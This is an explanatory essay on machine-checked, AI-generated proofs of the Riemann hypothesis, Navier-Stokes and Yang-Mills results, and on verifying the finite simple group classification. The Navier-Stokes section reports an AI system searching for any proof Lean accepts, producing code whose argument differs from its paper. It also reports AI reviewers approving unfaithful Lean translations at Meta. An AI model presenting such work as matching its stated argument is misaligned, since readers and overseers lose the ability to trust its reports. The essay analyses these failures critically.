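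According to the joint statement, the developers of two of the other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formally proved that their programs cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is strong evidence that another ordinary program would not add, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits it. A consistent system as powerful as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof about a checker must either assume something stronger than Lean's system or show only that the program applies Lean's rules correctly.

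The last possible sources of error are the compiler and the hardware. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could insert a flaw into the programs it translates, including new copies of itself, so that nobody could find the flaw by reading the source code. A random hardware fault is a much smaller worry, since dozens of people had recompiled the proof on their own machines by the time of the joint statement.

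This list also helps people judge claims to have refuted the proof. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes a critic who announced a potentially fatal flaw on the day of the release and won a large following online. Someone who cannot follow the mathematics can still ask which item on the list the critic says has failed. If the critic objects to a step in the middle of the argument, the objection implies that several kernels accepted an invalid step, and the critic should be able to identify it.

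### Is a certificate enough?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton had been sceptical of machine-checked proof for almost half a century. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work, and that formal derivations play almost no part in this. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes their remark that for almost all theorems no such derivation "ever took place or ever will". He uses case studies to argue that it is now often practical for authors to include one.

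OpenAI's release of 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October 2026 prompted DeMillo and Lipton to return to the subject. The company claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and 162 of the manuscripts came with Lean code. DeMillo and Lipton say that OpenAI soon had to withdraw and revise several manuscripts because of errors. They call the release "industrial pollution", because proofs now take almost no effort to produce but are as hard to read as ever. One specialist who spent two weeks on each manuscript (an invented figure) would need nearly 28 years to read all 722.

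Part of DeMillo and Lipton's case concerns specification, the translation of a problem into formal definitions. They expect AI-written definitions to contain many gaps like the one in Euler's formula, which says that for any solid with flat faces, the corners minus the edges plus the faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Euler had not thought of such solids, and mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula covers.

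Defenders of formal proof accept much of this. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) agrees that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification, and recommends reviewing and testing specifications more carefully than ever. The risk depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and number theorists have used the zeta function for well over a century. The risk is far greater when the statement needs hundreds of new definitions, written by the same AI system that wrote the proof. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that for truly interesting theorems "formal provers will always report *FAILED*". Proof checkers had already accepted proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and they accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that DeMillo and Lipton's paper appeared.

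DeMillo and Lipton also argue that machine checking leads to a regress, because someone has to check the checker. They say a mathematician must trust, among other things, the AI model's hidden reasoning and its translation into Lean. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* rightly replies that the kernel makes it unnecessary to trust the model, much as Cole's audience did not need to know how he found his factors. DeMillo and Lipton's argument is stronger for the kernel, the compiler and the machine, which still have to be trusted. They warn that one false result in a shared library could make every later theorem provable. But checkers that work from a complete export also check the library's proofs, so a false result would have to get past all of those checkers.

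Their strongest objection is to ask what anyone gains from knowing that an unreadable proof exists, even if the statement is right and the kernel is perfect. They think mathematicians value a proof for the ideas they can take from it, whereas a machine check yields only one bit of information, verified or not. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng made a similar complaint about Alpöge's proof, comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering (quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

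Knowing only that the hypothesis is true is worth more than DeMillo and Lipton allow. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a proof removes the "if". Neroli (2026), in *On the Fujii conjectures*, uses the hypothesis for one Dirichlet L-function to disprove one conjecture and prove another. Arguments like this work as long as the hypothesis is true, whatever ideas its proof contains. DeMillo and Lipton answer that conditional theorems were already valuable. They were valuable to someone looking for ideas, but someone who wants to know whether the conclusions are true learns that only once the hypothesis they rest on is proved.

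People have also taken ideas from machine-made proofs. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the minimum proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. By November Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, had proved a bound above two-thirds in a new way, using two older papers, and asked whether someone could have done so 26 years earlier. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. Within the month *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had built on it. People can improve a bound without deeply understanding how it was proved, so Ye's new proof is better evidence that they can absorb such work. All these arguments were short enough to write up as papers,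 unlike Alpöge's 17 million lines.

As a practical test, DeMillo and Lipton propose that anyone with an AI-generated proof present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the floor. By his own account, Alpöge could not yet have answered all of them. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Some people who formalise mathematics share part of this concern. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), a report on another very large project carried out with AI agents, concedes that producing proofs is not enough to give a community mathematics it "can trust and reuse".

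### Masullo's manuscript

Conrad had spent months checking a different proof. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome and Conrad's former doctoral student, had worked without AI for almost twelve years on a proof of the generalised hypothesis. Conrad thought the argument was credible and had no major gaps. He and Masullo had planned to spend about another year improving the text at Stanford before showing it to more specialists. But a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released the draft, hoping that others would check and formalise it quickly.

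Within eight hours several mathematicians had told Vakil about errors they had found with the help of AI models. According to the ixbt.com report *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026), Vakil wanted all of them fixed before anyone treated the proof as verified, and would not yet vouch even for its strategy. Masullo said that the paper was "in no way" ready for submission or circulation. On 30 November TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reported that he still had to deal with the problems. The manuscript is 940 pages long, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

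After months of reading Masullo's draft, Conrad had a view of the whole argument and could say why he found it promising, but he had missed errors that others found in a few hours. People could be almost sure that every step of Alpöge's proof was valid, though hardly anyone could say what the steps were for. Alpöge's files therefore give someone who cannot follow either proof good reason to believe the hypothesis, while Masullo's draft so far gives them little. But if Masullo can repair his argument, mathematicians will have a different proof of the theorem, one that its author understands.

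### The prize, and the search for a readable proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide. The institute may then appoint a committee of experts to examine the proof. No proof checker can satisfy the requirement of general acceptance, which is close to what DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described in 1979.

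On 22 November the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. The institute later moved it to a list of "active" problems, according to Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC in early December that it had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". A conventional journal article would start the two-year wait, though the institute can also accept other forms of publication.

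In his note, Alpöge hints at how the proof works, describing it as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on counting zeros with their multiplicity, meaning how many times over a polynomial is zero at a point. A polynomial of degree 60 has at most 60 zeros counted this way, so if one can build such a polynomial that is zero six times over at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, but Alpöge says that Claude found a substitute by linking a very long chain of "theta lifts", an advanced construction from number theory.

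Rubinstein has written a 15-step account of the main argument. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises the central idea as building objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. A simple case shows why this is useful: a whole number divisible by 1,000 but smaller in size than 1,000 must be zero.

The code has also become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, which proves the same five statements and has passed independent checks. They also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. According to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Alpöge had admitted that the original, though it compiled, contained a lot of obvious "garbage". In the same article Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, estimates that mathematicians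 working together could write out the proof in fewer than 10,000 pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000.

By about 1 December there were two accounts of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and the other, by Bartosz Naskręcki, of 1,155. AI wrote much of both, and no person had yet independently reviewed either in full. A kernel cannot check ordinary prose, so readers who want to learn the argument from these accounts must judge for themselves whether the text matches the code.

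## Navier-Stokes and Yang-Mills, 2026: was the claim the thing that was checked?

Anyone who reads the prose accounts of the Riemann proof has to judge whether they match the code. Mathematicians had faced the same difficulty two months earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, as both a paper and Lean code. In October three mathematicians reported that the paper and the code contain different proofs. Later that month the company announced that it had put Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, on a rigorous footing. A committee of physicists was satisfied with the result, but a critic replied that the official problem rules out this kind of theorem. Both problems, like the Riemann hypothesis, are on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of prize problems.

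### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as air or water, and engineers use them to design aircraft and study blood flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f*

where *u* is the velocity at each point and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The terms on the right are the push of the pressure *p*, the effect of the viscosity ν, which evens out differences in speed, and any outside force *f*. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense. Nobody knew whether a motion that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether it can "blow up", meaning that the speed grows without limit within a finite time.

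The Clay Institute's text lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would settle the prize problem. Under A and B, smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force. Under C and D, there is some smooth starting motion and some smooth force for which no smooth solution exists. C concerns infinite space, and D concerns a space that repeats in every direction. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion, and the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer, thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. The fluid's total energy stays finite throughout.

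A mathematician who is free to choose the force can make a fluid move in almost any way, by putting the desired motion into the equation and defining the force as whatever is left over. But if the speed in that motion goes to infinity, the force usually does too, and an infinite force producing an infinite speed is unsurprising. The proof needs a motion in which the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

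Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed this approach without AI. By 2023, according to Quanta Magazine, they had proved blow-up with a "messy" force for a version of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. In August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, used AI to get the same result with a smooth force. OpenAI heard a rumour connected with their work and had its own agents, copies of an unreleased AI model, work on the prize problems. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier-Stokes proof in about 88 hours, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and verify the Lean version. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it has admitted. The company denies using his and Alpöge's prompts or proofs, and says it does not intend to claim the prize.

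Scientific American notes that most experts usually write the problem without the force because they had assumed it made no difference to whether a fluid blows up. The official text includes the force, so a proof of C is a legitimate answer to the prize problem. But that proof leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it, which is the question many mathematicians had in mind. Lean can check a proof of either statement, but it can't be used to check which one people wanted to know about.

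### A paper that teaches little

The code description in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* gives the two theorems that Lean checked. The theorem for C is that, for every viscosity, there are a smooth starting motion and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. One flow that blows up does not prove this, because another solution with the same starting motion and force might stay smooth. The proof also has to show that any two such solutions agree for as long as both stay smooth.

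The 166-page paper argues for the same theorems in ordinary mathematical language. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), few mathematicians think the result is wrong, mainly because the Lean code compiles. They have had much more trouble with the text. James Maynard, the Oxford mathematician who later commented on the Riemann proof, found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the text. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans". It does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

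These complaints concern the proof's usefulness as well as its style. Mathematicians hoped that a solution would give them new tools for understanding complicated flows, including turbulence. To apply an idea from a proof to another problem, they need to know which of the proof's hundreds of estimates contain the idea and which are routine, and a paper can give every step without making this clear.

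Buckmaster called OpenAI's paper terribly written. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026), he also called the AI-written proof that he and Alpöge had produced "the most horrendous" he had seen, although Lean had verified it. He had meant to rewrite it before publication, but says OpenAI's announcement forced him to release it early. He did, however, put the key ideas in the introduction.

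Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a statement on 11 September about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. They wrote that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the primary goal of understanding, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage mathematics. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help it review and publish results, but the group has no say in how fast the company pursues new results.

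### One theorem, two proofs

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean checked a different argument from the one in OpenAI's paper. They say that readers who struggle with the paper therefore cannot take the comfort that a proof checker's acceptance usually provides.

They start with the school-level theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They asked ChatGPT to turn a faulty proof of it into Lean code. The proof claims that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that both factors are at least zero. The first claim fails at *x* = 0, where the expression is 1 but the product is −1, and the second fails whenever *x* is less than 1. ChatGPT returned code that compiles, but the code uses the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), from which the theorem does follow. A user who saw only that Lean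 had accepted the code might conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

This happens because the AI system stops once Lean accepts its proof of the theorem. The system uses the text as a guide when writing and revising that proof, but no step in this process checks whether the proof still follows the text's reasoning. If the text contains an error, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

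Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof. One concerns an estimate for functions on a surface that repeats in two directions. An operation *N* measures how fast such a function changes along a fixed, slanted direction. Given a function *F*, the proof needs a limit on how large a function can be if applying *N* to it gives *F*.

The usual method is to write *F* as a sum of waves, each with a whole-number frequency in both directions, say *a* and *b*. Apart from a constant factor, *N* multiplies each wave by (√2 − 1)*a* + *b*, so undoing *N* means dividing by that number. Some of these numbers are very small. When *a* is 12 and *b* is −5, the number is about −0.029, and dividing by it makes the wave 34 times as large. The paper bounds this enlargement, which grows at most in proportion to the overall frequency, *k*.

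The total is therefore finite only if the waves in *F* shrink quickly as *k* increases, which they do if *F* is smooth enough. If the first four derivatives of *F* are bounded, a wave of frequency *k* has a height of at most a constant divided by *k*⁴. Dividing by the small numbers raises this bound by a factor of roughly *k*, to about 1/*k*³. The number of waves with a frequency near *k* is roughly proportional to *k*, so together they contribute at most about 1/*k*², and the sum of these contributions over all *k* is finite. This is why the paper uses bounds on the first four derivatives of *F* to bound the answer, and bounds on the first *m* + 4 to bound the answer's first *m* derivatives.

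The matching theorem in the Lean code requires five more derivatives instead of four, because it adds up the waves in a different way. That makes it weaker, but the difference is harmless here because the functions in the code have as many derivatives as needed. Given the paper's bound on the small numbers, the calculation above shows that four are enough. But this reason to believe the paper's estimate comes from following the argument, and Lean's check of the code doesn't strengthen it.

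The second mismatch is in the part of the proof that shows two solutions must agree. The paper and the code both bound a quantity involving the pressure. The paper's bound uses only the size of the difference between the two solutions, while the code's bound also uses how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The code also uses different mathematical tools to prove its bound, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

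Bastounis and colleagues say that the paper's argument needs the same scrutiny as any other paper's, and that it had not yet received it. They do not say whether the argument is correct. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News, in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, that he did not think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". Lean gives very strong support to the theorem and to the proof in the code, but not to the proof in the paper. News reports blurred this distinction when they said, as Scientific American did, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness.

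Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team found the mismatch between formula and code after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI confirmed it. Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician in the group, still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

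OpenAI's reply would be good news if both proofs are valid, because a second proof can give mathematicians new ideas. But OpenAI concedes that Lean has checked only one of them. It had accurately described the code as a formalisation of the "results" in the paper, and a careful reader would notice that this description doesn't cover the paper's arguments. Someone who only wants to know whether fluids can blow up in this way can ignore the difference between the proofs. It matters most to people working through the 166 pages to learn something, because they can no longer assume that a step they don't understand is correct.

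### How hard is it to translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation in general, which they summarise by saying that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". They imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial equation containing a number *n* and several unknowns. The textbook defines *n* as the smallest whole number (counting from 0) for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

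The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if there is such an *n*. Suppose the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*. Then *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is a solution for every *n*, so no number fits the textbook's definition. A faithful translator would have refused to translate the passage, but Lean may accept a translation anyway. One of Lean's commands for "the smallest number in this set" returns 0 when the set is empty, so *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and Lean confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

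The theorem is that no program can always tell when to refuse. Mathematicians already knew that for any computer program, one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*. Asking whether the equation lacks a solution for some *n* is therefore the same as asking whether the program runs for ever on some input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a given program stops on a given input. The question here is harder, because even with an oracle that could answer Turing's question, you would have to try the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. You would eventually find an input on which the program runs for ever if there is one, but if there is none you would search for ever without knowing. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method avoids this once the equation has nine or more unknowns.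 More complicated definitions lead to still harder problems, without limit, which is what their summary means.

A result about every possible text does not show how often translation fails on the texts people write. Similarly, no general method can decide whether programs stop, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. A human translator who followed a fixed method would face the same limit. A textbook author who defines a number is expected to prove that it exists, so a translator can insist on seeing the proof. Lean's library has another command for the smallest number with a given property, which works only if the user supplies a proof that there is one. A translator who always used it would sometimes reject a sound passage for lack of a proof, but would never make this error. The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is always right, but Bastounis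 and colleagues leave open the possibility of one that sometimes reports that it cannot answer.

The theorem also has little to do with what went wrong in the Navier-Stokes translation. One estimate had a discrepancy between four derivatives and five, and noticing it did not require solving an undecidable problem. When asked about that estimate, GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy in under three and a half minutes. The translation drifted from the original because OpenAI's system was searching for any proof that Lean would accept.

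A project at Meta provides better evidence about practice. In the spring of 2026 the company said that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Its researchers knew that a translation could compile without being faithful, so they had the translations checked for faithfulness, but mostly by other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta said it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that in the book on algebraic geometry, the project had succeeded only with material already in Lean's library.

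These complaints came from people who had looked at particular books, not from a survey of all 26, but they show that AI reviewers can approve translations that an expert rejects at a glance.

### The part a person has to read

A reader who wants to know only whether a theorem is true needs just the final statement and its definitions to be faithful. Lean's library already contained that statement for the Riemann hypothesis. For Navier-Stokes, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* states all four of the Clay Institute's alternatives in Lean, which also provided an independent version to compare with OpenAI's.

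Stating the Navier-Stokes problem in Lean requires care at time zero. The official problem covers only times from zero onwards, so the rate of change at zero must be calculated from later times alone. Lean's ordinary derivative uses times on both sides of a point, and gives the value 0 if the function has no derivative there. A programmer who used it could write an equation with a meaningless value for the acceleration at time zero. Google DeepMind's version uses a derivative restricted to times from zero onwards, and its notes explain the choice.

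A worse mistake can look harmless. Suppose a programmer wants to say that the Navier-Stokes problem has an answer one way or the other, and writes, "for any starting motion and any force, either a smooth solution exists or it does not." Lean would accept a one-line proof, since every statement is either true or false. The prize problem is to determine which of the two holds, and for which motions and forces. The two versions use nearly the same words, so a reader has to notice where "for any" appears to tell them apart.

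People can check whether a proved statement matches the original problem without following the proof, but they need to understand the problem. For Navier-Stokes, a good student of the subject could compare the final statement with the official text. The check is much harder for Yang-Mills, because experts have never fully settled what it would mean for the theory to exist.

### Yang-Mills: what the committee checked

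Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces: electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments very closely, but nobody has shown that the theory is mathematically consistent without approximations. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem. A solution must prove that the theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

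On 26 October OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of several theories of this family. These included quantum chromodynamics, which describes the strong force and the quarks it acts on, and what the company called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the theory of all the known particles. It said the work also proved that pure Yang-Mills theory exists, which it described as part of the prize problem, but it did not claim to have proved the mass gap.

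Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI published its new results in mathematics and computer science but let an outside group decide when to release the physics. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, led the group of five eminent physicists and mathematical physicists, which also included Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Jaffe. OpenAI gave them a 1,147-page text, and they said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it.

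Until the details were published, outsiders had only the company's word and the committee's reputation. OpenAI's own mathematical advisers called for publication at once. Lean users had seen a similar case in January, when a newcomer to their forum asked about a man named Budden, who claimed to have a Lean proof that the Navier-Stokes equations always behave well. The reply was that the promised file had not appeared (Freeman, 2026, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*), so there too outsiders had no code to check.

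On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and released the Lean code, which has about a million lines. According to Mint, its five members had checked that the code corresponds to the problem. This was the right thing to check, since Lean had already checked the proof's steps, and the members were unusually well qualified to read the definitions. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the long text, which they continued to withhold.

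Withholding the text made less sense once the code was public. Within hours, other groups had started using AI agents to write explanations from the code. The committee released the text after about a month of secrecy in all. It acknowledged the controversy but defended its decision to check an unsolicited claim before distributing it. It also published further assessments, which again mainly addressed whether the code agrees with the claims made in ordinary language. Those on quantum chromodynamics and the unified theory were far from complete.

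### Does the theorem answer the question?

Peter Woit, the Columbia mathematician who had doubted that Lean could check Scholze's theorem, raised an objection that does not depend on any mistake in the code. He argues that OpenAI proved existence only in a weak sense, which the official problem excludes. Jaffe and Witten wrote that they "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part, unless the proof also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. The axioms are the basic conditions that mathematicians expect a quantum field theory to satisfy, including consistency with special relativity.

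Knowing how one might construct the theory helps explain what they were excluding. A standard approach replaces space-time with a grid of points, on which the theory is well defined, and then makes the grid finer and finer. Mathematicians hope that the results approach a limit, which would be the true theory, but proving this directly is very hard. A compactness argument instead shows that the results stay within certain bounds, which implies that the results for some selection of ever finer grids must approach a limit.

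The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. From any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, you can select infinitely many entries that approach a limit. But the list 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has two such limits, depending on which entries you select. And in the list 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, every number is greater than zero, while the limit is zero. A compactness argument for Yang-Mills theory could similarly leave open whether there is only one limit, and whether the limit keeps the properties of the theories on the grids. Each grid theory might have a mass gap while the limit has none. The limit might even be a theory in which particles never affect one another, which mathematicians have long known how to construct.

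If Woit has described the theorem correctly, OpenAI was wrong to present it as part of the prize problem, even if the code is sound. According to Mint, the committee reached the opposite verdict, judging that the proof clears the first of the problem's two hurdles. Jaffe helped to write the exclusion and presumably knows what it was meant to exclude, which counts in the committee's favour. But the exclusion is plainly worded, and it covers the proof unless the code also establishes enough about the limit. The committee's defenders therefore need to name the properties proved in the code and explain why they are strong enough to count. Woit says that OpenAI has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable to it.

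Witten's comments do not settle the matter. He told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone", which could be true on either reading. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle, and thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap, and guesses a proof of it is "pretty far off". He does not expect the new result to change how physicists work.

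Woit and the committee disagree about what the theorem means for a problem written in English, so running Lean again would not help to decide between them. Lean also could not detect the mismatch in the Navier-Stokes proof, because it had no access to the argument in the paper. In both cases a machine could certify every step in the code, but people still had to compare the code with something outside it. For Navier-Stokes, three mathematicians found the differences in a few weeks, and nobody disputes them. For Yang-Mills, the comparison requires a view about what a satisfactory theory would be, and even specialists can disagree about that. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reports.

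OpenAI's broader claims about physics go further beyond what the code can support. The unified theory in the released text has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. Woit concludes that the theory cannot complete the Standard Model, and adds that the simplest theory of this type disagrees with experiment even with a Higgs field. He also found nothing in the material on quantum chromodynamics about the features by which physicists would recognise the strong force, such as very light particles called pions or the fact that quarks never appear alone.

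## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof divided among a hundred people

Nobody disputes what the classification of finite simple groups means, whereas specialists disagree about the meaning of the Yang-Mills result. But the proof of the classification is too long for one person to check. About a hundred mathematicians each proved a part, and in 1983 the leader of the effort announced that the proof was complete. One large part was missing until 2004.

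### The theorem

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row gives a member of the collection, and each can be undone. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the rotations of a cube as an example. You can rotate a cube in 24 ways that leave it looking the same, because any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations.

Many groups break into smaller ones, much as 24 factors into 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. Each rotation of the cube rearranges its three axes (up–down, left–right and front–back) in one of six ways. The four rotations that leave every axis where it was are doing nothing and a half turn about each axis. The 24 rotations therefore break into a group of six and a group of four, and these break further into groups of 2, 3, 2 and 2. A *simple* group, such as the 60 rotations of a twenty-sided die, does not break down in this way.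 The same simple groups can fit together in more than one way, whereas a set of primes has only one product. For example, adding hours on a 24-hour clock gives a different group from the cube's, with the same four pieces.

The classification theorem is that every finite simple group is of one of these kinds:

- a group with a prime number of elements, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
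- an alternating group, which consists of all the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce;
- a group of Lie type, which roughly means a group of matrices (square tables of numbers) whose entries come from a finite number system;
- one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups.

The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³. According to *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (Solomon, 1995), mathematicians found 21 of the 26 sporadic groups between 1965 and 1974, often predicting a group years before anyone could construct it. They predicted the Monster in 1973 and constructed it in 1980. The full list is useful because a question about all finite groups often reduces to one about simple groups, which mathematicians can then answer one kind at a time. In a survey written while the classification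 was under way, Aschbacher (1979) gave three examples of such questions, each more than fifty years old.

### One plan, many authors

The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, most of them published between 1955 and 1983. Reading it at one page an hour, 40 hours a week, would take more than seven years.

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that a simple group with an odd number of elements must have a prime number of them. Every other simple group therefore has an even number of elements and contains an involution, a transformation that undoes itself when repeated, like a half turn. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University set out a plan for finding all these groups by studying the elements that commute with an involution, meaning those for which the order of the two transformations makes no difference. He and his colleagues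 sorted the groups into three main cases:

- Groups with very few commuting involutions. Gorenstein, John Walter, Richard Brauer and others dealt with these.
- Groups that resemble matrix groups over number systems in which 1 + 1 is not 0. Michael Aschbacher of Caltech led this work, and many others took on separate problems within it.
- Groups that resemble matrix groups over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. The authors divided these by a whole number *e*, which roughly measures how many independent commuting elements of odd order the group has room for. Gorenstein and Richard Lyons took *e* of 4 or more, and Aschbacher took *e* = 3. Geoffrey Mason of the University of California, Santa Cruz, took the *quasithin* groups, for which *e* is at most 2.

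The proof combines its cases in the same way as the proof of the four-colour theorem. Suppose the list is incomplete, and take the smallest simple group missing from it. Any simple group inside this group is smaller and so must be on the list, which let each author use everything known about the listed groups. If the cases cover every group and each case rules out the missing one, the list is complete.

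This allowed a hundred people to work separately, but it also meant that one missing case put the others in doubt. An unknown quasithin group, for example, could have turned up inside larger groups, and the proofs of the other cases relied on there being no unknown groups there.

### The quasithin gap

According to doc.surf's copy of the Wikipedia article *classification of finite simple groups*, Gorenstein was relying on wrong information about the quasithin case when he announced the classification in 1983. Mason had announced a result in 1980 and written a manuscript of about 800 pages, but it had serious gaps and he never finished or published it.

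Specialists learned of the problem long before most of the people who used the theorem. Aschbacher admitted in 2004 that ten years earlier he had often called the classification a theorem although he knew that, formally, it was not one. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in 2003 that he had argued with group theorists about this for years. They told him that the quasithin case was not a gap, only something nobody had written up, and that an incomplete manuscript existed. Serre thought this was the same as a gap, and he was right, because a mathematician can't check an argument that is not on paper. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith took seven years and 1,221 pages to write out the missing proof. They found no new simple group, so the list Gorenstein had announced was correct.

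In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher says the proof was a bit controversial even in the 1980s. Critics had reasons to doubt it besides the quasithin case. A group theorist quoted in *The Classification*, a page on the mathematician Mark Ronan's website, had once reached a contradiction by assuming that the Rudvalis group, a sporadic group, existed. It does exist, and a colleague had "disproved" it too. The theorist worried that another real group "might have been disproved somewhere in the classification programme" by someone with no strong reason to expect it to exist.

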